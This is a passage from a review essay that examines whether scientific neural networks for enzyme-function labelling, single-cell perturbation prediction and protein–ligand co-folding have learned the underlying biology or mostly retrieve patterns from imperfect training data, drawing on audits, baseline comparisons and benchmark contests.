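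In at least one case, the network correctly predicted the function of an enzyme that UniProt had mislabelled. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the network predicted malate dehydrogenase. Kim and colleagues produced the protein in another organism, tested it and confirmed the prediction. This counts against the claim that a system must repeat every error in its data. It is weaker evidence that the network models enzyme chemistry, because a retrieval system could have made the same prediction if most similar proteins were labelled correctly.

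For more direct evidence, Kim and colleagues examined the network's attention scores, which indicate how much weight its transformer layers give to each position in the sequence. In malate dehydrogenase from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, scores were high at the active site, where the reaction takes place, and at the positions that bind a helper molecule. The network had evidently learned to find parts of the sequence that matter for function without being given their locations, although paralogues with different functions often have similar active sites.

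Kim and colleagues then applied the program to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions lacked sufficient experimental evidence. It predicted EC numbers for 464 of them, and 390 of these numbers were complete. For laboratory tests, the researchers randomly picked one protein from each of three broad classes of reaction, among candidates that other methods had failed to label and that software predicted to be soluble. All three proteins (YgfF, YciO and YjdM) showed the predicted activity in the test tube, and each was more active than an enzyme of the same type from another bacterium. For YgfF and YjdM, the most similar training sequence had a different label, so the network had not simply copied that sequence's label.

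### The audit of 453 predictions

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier. When she read the claim that it had the same function as another *E. coli* protein, TsaC, she knew from her own experiments that this was wrong (Thomas, 2025, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*). She and her colleagues then checked 453 of the *E. coli* predictions individually against databases, published papers and analyses of protein families.

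| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: the function belongs to a paralogue | 42 |
| Wrong: other evidence contradicts the label | 77 |
| Wrong: implausible repeat of the same label | 126 |

The auditors accepted 166 predictions, or 37 per cent, and rejected 245, or 54 per cent. Very few of the accepted predictions were discoveries. For 121 proteins, the August 2024 version of UniProt listed the exact EC number predicted, and in 87 per cent of these cases the number was already in the version that supplied the training data. The auditors call this contamination of the training data. For another 15 proteins, UniProt described the same function in words but gave only a partial EC number or none. Published work supported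 the three correct predictions that UniProt lacked, including the one for YgfF.

These verdicts are one team's reading of evidence that varies in strength. An experiment showing that a protein does something else is a stronger reason to reject a prediction than the unlikelihood that many genes in one genome have the same specific function. Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

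### YciO and the limits of a test-tube result

TsaC carries out the first step in a chemical modification that all organisms need on their transfer RNA, which brings amino acids to the cell's protein-building machinery. YciO belongs to the same protein family. Kim and colleagues measured its activity in the TsaC reaction at 0.0705 units per milligram, roughly 6 to 13 times the published values for the corresponding enzyme from *Bacillus subtilis*. By that comparison, the prediction looked correct.

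De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC instead. At the same enzyme concentration and in similar conditions, YciO made the product at 0.14 nanomolar per minute and TsaC at 2,800 nanomolar per minute, so TsaC was 20,000 times as active. Experiments in living cells also showed that *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO.

YciO probably has a different function. Part of its surface has a strong positive charge, which suits it to binding RNA, and TsaC lacks this patch. In many species, the gene for YciO is next to the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, a component of the machinery that builds proteins. The auditors suspect that YciO's function involves ribosomal RNA but consider the question open. They think YciO's faint TsaC activity is probably left over from the two proteins' common ancestor.

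Kim and colleagues set out to discover what unknown *E. coli* proteins do, and YciO's trace of activity in a test tube is not enough to establish its function. The label could still be defended on the narrow ground that an EC number names a reaction and YciO does carry out that reaction. YjdM similarly broke down phosphonoacetate in the test tube, but its gene usually lies far from others involved in using such compounds, and earlier genetic work had refuted a role for YjdM in that process. The auditors marked this prediction uncertain.

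The YciO error resembles ordinary paralogue errors in databases. YciO shares most of TsaC's active-site amino acids, and the most similar sequence in the training set was labelled TsaC. The motifs the network attended to most matched a standard signature for the TsaC family. Kim and colleagues took this match as a sign that the network understood the protein's functional regions, but they should expect the same match if the network had learned to recognise the family without distinguishing its branches. The network gave the TsaC label for YciO a score of 0.91, much higher than its scores for YgfF (0.63) and YjdM (0.61).

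### Mycothiol and the missing context

DeepECtransformer labelled the *E. coli* protein YjhQ a mycothiol synthase (EC 2.3.1.189). Mycothiol is a small molecule that some bacteria make, but *E. coli* does not make it and lacks the other enzymes in the pathway. A biologist with the whole genome could rule out this function without an experiment. The network receives only one protein's sequence at a time, so its predictions cannot account for whether the rest of the pathway is present.

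Other mistakes came from missing context. The network predicted that YrhB has the same function as QueD, another *E. coli* enzyme. Mutants without QueD lose this activity, so YrhB evidently does not supply it in the cell. Experiments had also shown that three enzymes whose genes are close together on the chromosome help break down the sugar acid D-threonate. The network assigned them functions from elsewhere in metabolism, although it got the first three parts of the EC number right for two of them.

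Many paralogue errors followed this pattern. The protein YegV belongs to a large family of enzymes that add phosphate to sugars, and UniProt lists it as EC 2.7.1.- because the particular sugar is unknown. The network filled in the missing fourth part with that of a relative, KdgK. UniProt listed YjhQ as an uncharacterised enzyme of type 2.3.1, so the network may well have been right about its broad chemistry. The audit assessed the complete number, which is the right test of a specific claim but gives no credit for partial knowledge.

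### Twelve false histidine kinases

Missing context does not explain the 126 implausible repeats. The network labelled 12 of the 453 proteins as histidine kinases (EC 2.7.13.3), which many bacteria use to sense their surroundings. Databases list 29 of these enzymes in *E. coli*, but none of the 12 proteins resembles any histidine kinase family in sequence, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. One, FepE, is involved in transporting iron. The network also assigned 15 proteins to one class of sugar transporters, but only four belonged there. The other 11 came from unrelated transporter families.

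A similarity search would probably not have mislabelled these proteins as histidine kinases, since it would have found no histidine kinase that resembled them. The auditors think that when the network cannot find useful features in a sequence, it assigns labels that were frequent in training. This is retrieval by frequency, which is cruder than nearest-neighbour matching. Kim and colleagues used a training method that reduces the influence of common labels, but they still found that the network did better on EC numbers with more training sequences (correlation 0.69).

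The training set may have made this worse. It contained only enzymes, so it had no examples of proteins for which every label was wrong. Kim and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on enzymes. A threshold that works well for distinguishing enzyme functions may be far too low for a transport protein or a protein that switches genes on and off, and the *E. coli* proteins included both.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues looked for signs of this fallback in the network's behaviour. They estimated how much each residue contributed to a prediction using LIME, a method that alters parts of an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. Correct predictions depended on a small number of residues, often at positions known to matter for the reaction. In the average profile for each group of wrong predictions, hardly any residue stood out. The researchers conclude that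 the network made little use of the sequence when it went wrong.

This fits the false histidine kinases well but is less convincing for paralogues such as YciO, where the network gave a high score to a label that matched the protein's family. A network can rely on so many residues that no single one appears important. Averaging across proteins also flattens the profile when the important residues lie at different positions in different proteins. The difference between the groups is suggestive and could help researchers flag doubtful predictions, but it does not prove that the network failed to use the sequence in every wrong case.

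### How much the errors prove

The audited proteins were unusually hard to label. Biologists have studied *E. coli* for decades, but about a quarter of its proteins still have no precise known function, largely because the usual methods fail on them. The network could get 54 per cent of these proteins wrong and still do well on ordinary enzymes, which can be given the known label of a close relative. But the error rate shows that the network's high test scores were a poor guide to its reliability on unknown proteins, the use that Kim and colleagues wanted to demonstrate.

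Some unknown proteins may have functions that nobody has described. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot name such a function, whatever it has learned about chemistry, and neither could a perfect chemist who had to answer from the same list. The neural network also could not name many known functions, because Kim and colleagues dropped labels with few sequences. In July 2023, the EC system contained 8,056 complete numbers, but the network could choose from only 2,802. These failures come from the task that the designers set and are not evidence of retrieval. However, the network could have withheld an answer, as a chemist who recognised that no label fitted would have done.

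DeepECtransformer appears to have learned useful but uneven associations between sequence features and reactions. YgfF and the alga's malate dehydrogenase show that it did not always copy the nearest label. The false histidine kinases show that, on unfamiliar proteins, it could give a wrong answer when reporting no match would have been better. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the auditors edited the network's internal activity to test for a representation of the chemistry itself.

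### Similarity search as a baseline

The standard baseline is BLASTp, a program that finds the most similar known protein so that researchers can copy its label. It uses no neural network and is a clear example of approximate retrieval. *EC-Bench* (Davoudi, Henry and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 468 enzymes from a recent version of Swiss-Prot. When the training set could include close relatives of the test enzymes, BLASTp had an F1 score of 0.502 for complete EC numbers, and EnzBert, a language model adapted to proteins, scored 0.475. After the team removed training sequences with more than about 30 per cent similarity to the test enzymes, EnzBert scored 0.463 and BLASTp 0.431.

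The small drop in EnzBert's score suggests that it relies less on close relatives than BLASTp does. But Davoudi and colleagues warn that almost all existing database labels came from similarity searches. This favours BLASTp in benchmarks that use those labels, because BLASTp is itself a similarity search.

*Comparative Assessment of Protein Large Language Models for Enzyme Commission Number Prediction*, published in BMC Bioinformatics in 2025, found that BLASTp was marginally better overall but that the language models did better on some EC numbers. The same comparison included a hand-checked set from a single family, the halogenases, which attach atoms such as chlorine to other molecules. On this set, CLEAN, a neural network that learns to place enzymes with the same function close together, predicted complete EC numbers with an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.583 for BLASTp.

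A set of 149 bacterial proteins called Price-149 is more informative, because experiments support its labels and similarity searches often mislabel its proteins. Davoudi and colleagues found that DeepECtransformer had the best score for complete EC numbers, 0.427, just ahead of CLEAN. But they could not retrain DeepECtransformer, so they could not rule out data leakage. *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning* reports an F1 score of 0.70 on the same set for a newer method, MPA-EC. Newer networks seem to be getting better at labeling proteins for which copying the most similar protein's label fails, although differences in training data make scores from separate studies hard to compare.

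### Predictions beyond the label list

Ma and colleagues built EnzPlacer to get around the fixed list by placing an enzyme in roughly the right area when its exact label is absent from training. To test it, they kept every enzyme with certain complete EC numbers out of training but left in others that shared the first three parts. EnzPlacer got the first two parts right for 43.5 per cent of the experimentally supported test enzymes and the first three right for 35.6 per cent. On enzymes without even a distant relative in the training set, these figures fell to 30.3 and 22.6 per cent, but BLASTp's performance fell much more sharply.

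EnzPlacer still predicts function by finding the nearest training example, but it searches a learned space in which enzymes with similar EC numbers lie close together. Distance in this space tracks function better than a direct comparison of sequences does. The method is therefore approximate retrieval, yet it extends to labels absent from its training data. Its accuracy falls steadily as the training examples become less similar to the enzyme being classified, as expected of a retrieval method.

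*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports a related but stricter test, using a protein language model that learns from large numbers of sequences without function labels. The researchers trained a classifier on features extracted from the model's internal activity, leaving out all enzymes that shared the first three parts of an EC number, and repeated this for 60 such groups. The classifier identified the general type of reaction for 47.7 per cent of the excluded enzymes, compared with 26.6 per cent for a baseline that used only fragments of three amino acids and 14.3 per cent for random guessing among the seven types. Raw sequences thus appear to carry some general information about chemistry that the fragments miss. A comparison with BLASTp, or with always guessing the most common type, would have been a harder test.

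*ProtNote* describes a system that takes a text description of a function as input, so it can score functions outside its training list. The system was trained on a different vocabulary of protein functions and never on EC numbers. Its average precision on EC numbers was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the better of two language models, so it transferred some knowledge but was far from reliable.

*RXNRECer Enables Fine-grained Enzymatic Function Annotation through Active Learning* (2026) presents a system that predicts reactions directly, without first assigning EC numbers. EC numbers are a lossy description of chemistry, since one number can cover several reactions and one reaction can have several numbers. In the paper, a similarity search that linked proteins straight to reactions did better than the same kind of search that went through EC numbers first. Some errors therefore come from the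 labelling scheme and would persist even if every EC number in the database were correct.

A program can also learn when to give no answer. Hua and Grimaud (2026), in *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline*, first use a classifier to decide whether a protein is an enzyme. If it is, a second stage assigns the EC numbers that have a probability of at least 0.7. This design addresses the weakness behind the false histidine kinases. The pipeline's F1 score for complete EC numbers, with common labels counting for more, was 0.90 on 25,778 proteins that shared at most 38.4 per cent of their sequence with any training protein.

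However, 1,275 of the 3,021 labels in Hua and Grimaud's training set had only one example. The first stage also depends on missing labels, because the researchers initially counted a protein as a non-enzyme if its entry mentioned no enzyme activity. They used only well-annotated entries and later rechecked the presumed non-enzymes, but an undiscovered enzyme among them would still have given the classifier a false training example.

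### How wrong labels return as training data

A wrong prediction can end up in the next system's training data. Someone enters it in a database, software copies it to similar proteins, and another group downloads the original and the copies as training labels. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues note that protein language models are becoming standard tools for copying labels. Kim and colleagues ran DeepECtransformer on 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes and released the results as a resource for finding new enzyme functions. They recommended review and experimental tests but acknowledged that nobody could test every unknown protein.

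Copies of one mistake do not cancel out the way independent errors can. Suppose software copies a wrong label from one protein to 99 related proteins, and an experiment later corrects the original. If nobody updates the copies, a network trained on all 100 proteins gets 99 wrong labels and one right one, so training rewards it for predicting the wrong label.

*Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) describes one such case. Experiments had shown that a bacterial enzyme in the Price set belonged under EC 1.1.1.48, but related database entries still carried old or incorrect numbers. When the researchers gave a language model the results of similarity searches, it followed the closest match and answered wrongly with EC 1.1.1.175. A version that chose its own searches found conflicting labels and also answered wrongly, but with a confidence of only 0.47. Without any search results, the model gave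 a third wrong number. All three answers were wrong only in the fourth part of the number.

Sokolova and Haslinger (2026) warn in *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families* that models trained on such databases may learn the databases' peculiarities instead of the rules that govern enzymes. They recommend testing many varied enzymes against many substances in the laboratory and recording failures as well as successes, since published data contain few negative results. This work is slow and attracts less attention than a new network. Thomas points out that Kim and colleagues' paper ranked in the top 5 per cent of research for online attention, while the preprint of the audit had only a fraction as many readers.

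## How cells respond to altered genes

A living cell uses thousands of genes at once, and changing the activity of one can change that of many others. Several groups have trained neural networks on gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to build a "virtual cell", a program that predicts what altering a gene will do before anyone does the experiment. Here the domain is how genes control one another, and the imperfect data are incomplete counts of RNA.

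### What single-cell measurements record

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, so the number of copies indicates how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the copies of each gene in thousands or even millions of individual cells. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that typically more than 90 per cent of these counts are zero. Some zeros are correct, because no cell uses every gene, but many occur because the method missed RNA that was in the cell. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company, reports that many current methods capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. Averaging over many cells reduces this random error but hides differences between the cells.

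Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after altering one of its genes. Instead, they compare a group of altered cells with a group of unaltered ones, the controls. They make the alterations, called perturbations, with CRISPR, a molecular tool that can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene.

*scBIG++* (2026) notes that existing measurements cover only a small fraction of the possible target genes, combinations, doses and cell types. Humans have nearly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. One of the standard datasets covers 124 of those pairs.

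### What a foundation model learns from

A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The single-cell models scGPT and scFoundation borrow this approach from language models, but their input is a cell's genes and RNA counts instead of a sentence. In the first stage of training, some of the counts are hidden and the network learns to predict them from the rest. This stage uses tens of millions of cells, according to the 2026 paper *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*.

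A network can fill in hidden counts by learning which genes tend to be active together, without representing which gene controls which. If genes A and B always rise together, A may control B, B may control A, or a third gene may control both. The effect of switching on A alone depends on which of these is true. Predicting the effects of such perturbations therefore tests whether a network has learned how genes depend on one another, beyond how they correlate.

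### Seven networks and two simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders ran this test on seven networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025). Five were foundation models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The last three were not designed for the task, so the researchers added a simple final layer to each. The other two networks, GEARS and CPA, were built to predict the effects of perturbations. GEARS also uses a database of gene functions, which can contain the same kinds of errors as enzyme labels.

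The main dataset came from K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

They compared the networks with two baselines that used no data on pairs. The no-change baseline always predicts the activity measured in control cells. The additive baseline adds up the two single-gene effects. If y<sup>A</sup> and y<sup>B</sup> are the measured activities after altering A alone and B alone, and y<sup>0</sup> is the activity in control cells, its prediction for the pair is

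y<sup>A</sup> + y<sup>B</sup> − y<sup>0</sup>.

The values are logarithms, so adding effects means multiplying RNA counts. Here is an invented example for one gene, G, with logarithms to base 2:

| Condition | Activity of G (log₂) | RNA copies of G |
|---|---|---|
| Control cells | 3 | 8 |
| A raised alone | 4 | 16 |
| B raised alone | 5 | 32 |
| Additive prediction for A and B | 6 | 64 |
| Measured with A and B raised | 8 | 256 |

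Altering gene A doubles the RNA count and altering gene B quadruples it, so the additive baseline, which sums the two effects on a log2 scale, predicts an eightfold rise. The measured rise is 32-fold, which is 2 log2 units higher. This is a synergy, in which two genes together do more than their separate effects imply. A fivefold rise would instead be buffering, in which the joint effect falls short of the sum.

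All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Error was the L₂ distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) over the 1,000 genes most active in control cells. Other measures and selections of genes gave the same overall result.

The additive baseline cannot predict departures from additivity, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested these separately. They examined the 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs, or 124,000 combinations, and identified 5,035 interactions, with an expected false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Buffering made up 2.3 per cent of all combinations and synergy 0.6 per cent. In most of the remaining interactions, the two single-gene effects pointed in opposite directions. The researchers then took each network's largest departures from the additive prediction and counted how many matched real interactions.

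No network did better than the no-change baseline. That baseline can get some predictions right on this test because it assumes both single effects vanish, which is a crude guess of buffering wherever those effects are large. The networks also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did. For example, two haemoglobin genes responded strongly to single perturbations, but five of the seven networks predicted almost no change in them when genes were perturbed in pairs.

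### Genes that nobody altered in training

Another test used genes whose perturbation was absent from training. It covered three datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of human retinal cells, and used CRISPR to lower gene activity. An additive baseline is impossible here because no measured single effect is available. The researchers used the mean baseline, which predicts the average over all perturbations in the training set, and a linear model:

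Y ≈ GWP<sup>T</sup> + b.

Y holds the activity of each measured gene under each perturbation, and b is the average that the mean baseline predicts. G represents each measured gene, and P each altered gene, as a short list of numbers called an embedding. W contains the weights that link the two sets of embeddings, and they can be calculated with a single formula. No deep network consistently beat the linear model or the mean baseline.

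The original papers reported better results partly because they used baselines that were easier to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for example, compared its model with a baseline that predicts no change, with CPA, and with a method that spreads effects along an inferred network of genes. CPA was not designed to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have predicted no change when any such gene was perturbed.

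Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake in running the networks less likely. Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, found that a simple method outperformed the leading deep networks.

### What losing to a baseline proves

The additive baseline has no information about which genes control which. A network that modeled these relationships should predict at least as well as the baseline, since its training set included all the single-gene effects, and should do better where two genes interact. The tested networks did neither. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT hardly changed from one perturbation to another, so anything they had learned about gene control had little effect. This is strong evidence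 that these networks did not use a world model of the cell in this test.

Losing to the additive baseline does not prove that a network has failed to model the cell, partly because a total error can hide a real ability. Suppose the baseline is exactly right for 994 genes and misses six synergies by 2 units each. Its L₂ error is √(6 × 2²) ≈ 4.9. A network that captures every synergy but is off by 0.2 on all 1,000 genes has a larger error, √(1,000 × 0.2²) ≈ 6.3, even though the baseline cannot predict synergies at all. The separate test on interactions answers this objection for the seven networks because it measured that ability directly.

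Noisy data may also have hidden a better method's advantage, but noise cannot explain the whole result for single genes, because one method consistently beat all the others. That method was the linear model with embeddings taken from perturbation experiments in the other cell line. Results from K562 helped to predict RPE1 and the reverse, especially for genes that behaved similarly in both. The improvement therefore came from earlier perturbation experiments rather than from data on millions of unaltered cells.

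A network may contain useful knowledge that its final layers use badly. To check, the researchers extracted embeddings from scGPT, scFoundation and GEARS and put them into the linear model. The linear model then predicted at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own final layers, so those layers were adding nothing useful. With the embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation, it also beat the mean baseline, but it did not consistently beat the same linear model with embeddings computed from the small training set alone. The networks had evidently learned something from training on unaltered cells, but not much that helped with this task.

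### The dispute over metrics

Mejia and colleagues, mostly from the company Shift Bioscience, blame much of the mean baseline's success on the way researchers score predictions. A common score is the Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from control cells. It is misleading when altered cells differ from the controls in the same way whichever gene the experimenters changed.

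Suppose every perturbation raises one gene by 2 and lowers another by 2, and one particular perturbation also raises a third gene by 1. The measured change is (2, −2, 1). The mean baseline predicts about (2, −2, 0), which has a correlation of 0.96 with the measured change but misses the only effect specific to this perturbation. If researchers measure changes from the average altered cell instead, the baseline no longer appears successful, because it predicts (0, 0, 0) when the true change is (0, 0, 1).

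In 10,000 simulated datasets, the mean baseline's Pearson delta rose with the size of this shared shift. Ordinary squared error has a different weakness. Most genes barely respond to any one perturbation, so a prediction can have a low average error while missing the few that do. Mejia and colleagues therefore give more weight to genes that distinguish one perturbation from the rest:

WMSE = Σ w<sub>i</sub>(μ<sub>i</sub> − μ̂<sub>i</sub>)²,

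where μ<sub>i</sub> is the measured average activity of gene i, μ̂<sub>i</sub> the predicted one and w<sub>i</sub> the gene's weight. They also estimate a realistic ceiling by splitting the cells with the same perturbation into halves and using one half to predict the other. On these measures the mean baseline fell to the level of an uninformative guess, while genuine predictors scored better. Training GEARS to minimise the weighted error also improved its predictions.

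Miller and colleagues extended the case in an October 2025 preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, which attributes the earlier negative findings largely to the metrics. *Nature Biotechnology* published the work in 2026. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) cites it under a more cautious title, with "can outperform" instead of "do outperform". In slides for a 2025 industry workshop at EMBL, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber acknowledge that systematic differences from the controls inflate the Pearson delta.

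The criticism is valid for the mean baseline, but beating an uninformative baseline is an undemanding test. The criticism also leaves the result for gene pairs largely unaffected, because the additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair and so does not succeed by predicting the average cell.

Later comparisons have mixed results. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine CRISPR datasets and finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40 per cent of the evaluations. Others contain a reproducible signal that the baselines don't explain, so a single average over all the evaluations is not very informative. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted only whether a gene would respond, or in which direction. A majority vote for each gene was 62 to 80 per cent accurate on selected data,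 but its accuracy fell sharply on the unfiltered data. The choice of test items can therefore make a baseline, as well as a network, look better than it is.

*The Delta Gap* (2026) tests retrieval directly. It uses GEARS's predictions to find similar perturbations in the training set, then averages their measured effects. These averages had a correlation of 0.211 with the true changes. Choosing the similar perturbations using the true changes instead, which no real method could do, raised the correlation to 0.592. The training data thus contained much more useful information than the method could find with GEARS's predictions.

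### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A contest with hidden answers avoids some of these problems, because entrants cannot choose the test after seeing the results. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. It measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after lowering the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, and released some of the results for training. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines across all metrics. Almost all of them had a higher average absolute error than the baseline.

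The contest did not penalise entries for falling below the baseline on that measure, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes how contestants raised their scores by transforming the predicted counts. In some cases, transformed random data scored higher than the top models. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training set. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a 15th-place entry based on a method from 1970.

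The rules changed in 2026, when teams received only unaltered cells from six new cell lines and a list of genes whose activity would be lowered, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Arc used three of the lines for the public leaderboard and three for the final test, and scored the entries on six metrics against its own unpublished experiments. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira scored 0.3263.

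The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. They could do this because 277 of the 300 genes already appeared in public experiments on K562 cells. FlowState used no pretrained foundation model. It combined 222 public datasets after careful work to make them comparable. Xaira used a pretrained model, X-Cell, with 4.9 billion weights. Xaira Therapeutics had announced in March that X-Cell accurately predicted the results of experiments that were not in its training data. For the contest, the team combined X-Cell's output with earlier experimental results and applied a statistical correction to the combination.

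This is approximate retrieval with adjustment, and Arc's analysis suggests that the adjustment was too small. When the same gene was lowered in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten leading models on the public leaderboard predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models carried over what the cell lines had in common but missed many of their differences. They also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes in the leaderboard data, while the median prediction from Illumina's model was about 500. DeepTech深科技 reports that David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said current models added little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

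### The evidence at the end of 2026

Some new networks do beat baselines in their developers' own tests. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports beating all its competitors on nearly all of 12 metrics for two large datasets and placing second on a smaller one. It also finds that simple baselines that do well on one dataset often fail on others. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) also presents a new network, but its results are less favourable to deep learning. In one test, the network had a Pearson delta of 0.460, the best among the deep models, while a linear model reached 0.515 using embeddings that a language model had produced from descriptions of genes.

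The broadest claim comes from Google's *CellGemma*, which introduces a language model adapted to cells and trained on more than 564 million cell states. Google reports that the model captures nearly 50 per cent more biological signal than a simple average and was the only model to beat the average in all 32 evaluations. It predicts how a response differs from the typical one, which addresses the weakness that Mejia and colleagues identified in older training methods. The figures are Google's own, and the average is a weaker baseline than a linear model or the measured response of another cell line.

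Google's academic partners also tested some predictions in the laboratory, looking for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. Several of the suggested drugs worked, and the immune cells then destroyed tumour cells that they could not clear before. The predictions can therefore be useful. To show that CellGemma had found more than existing knowledge would suggest, the researchers would need to compare its success rate with that of drugs chosen by a specialist or a simple search.

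The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models outperform simple baselines. The claim that deep networks never do is now too strong. But the best entries in the contest with hidden answers relied on measured responses from other cells. The contest also covered only changes to single genes, so it did not repeat the test on gene pairs, where a model of how genes control one another should have its clearest advantage.

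## Predicting how small molecules bind to proteins

Most medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Biochemists call such a molecule a ligand, and the hollow it fits into a binding site or pocket. Chemists can improve a drug more easily if they know how it sits in its pocket, so several groups have trained neural networks to predict this. The best known is AlphaFold 3, a co-folding system that Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024. Co-folding systems predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Here the domain is the physics that holds proteins and ligands together, and the imperfect data is an archive of structures determined by experiment.

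### What co-folding systems learn from

AlphaFold 3 takes as input the protein's amino acid sequence and a chemical description of the ligand. Software also finds related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that vary together across related proteins are probably close in space. The network starts with the atoms in random positions and shifts them in many small steps until they form a structure, which it outputs with a confidence score.

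The training structures come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Most of its entries rely on X-ray crystallography, which works only for proteins that form crystals. Researchers also study some protein families far more than others. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,600 recent protein–ligand structures, and the largest group of near-duplicates was 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme with different molecules attached. Some entries also leave out whether a ligand is left- or right-handed, so the description a network trains on may not match the structure.

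A common test counts a prediction as correct if the small molecule's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions. Most atoms are a few ångströms across. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeds on 80.5 per cent of PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, or 93.2 per cent when users specify the pocket where the molecule binds. AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that uses approximate physics, reaches about 60 per cent with the pocket specified. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes closely resembled a training structure, so a system could score well by retrieving patterns from its training data.

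### Spoiling the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. A system that retrieves positions from similar proteins should leave the ligand where it was, while one that models the physics should move it or, if it has to put the ligand somewhere, give the prediction a low confidence score.

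Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP carries negative charges, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids closest to ATP in three ways. In the first version, they replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and this removed most of the attractive contacts. In the second, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring filled the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

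| Change to the 11 amino acids | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Predictions of the four co-folding systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All found the site, AlphaFold 3 most precisely |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All kept ATP in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two kept ATP fully in the site; the others shifted it but stayed close |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | All kept ATP in the site |

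The glycine result is weak evidence of retrieval, since the simulations suggest that ATP would still bind much of the time. The other two results are stronger evidence. In several predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme with an inhibitor attached, using a structure that none of the systems had trained on. Three of the four placed the inhibitor correctly in the unaltered protein and kept it in nearly the same place after every alteration. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, misplaced it even in the unaltered protein.

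The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of alteration. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was in its original position in 78 per cent of those for unaltered proteins and 42 to 52 per cent of those for altered ones. The confidence score barely distinguished the ligands that moved from those that stayed.

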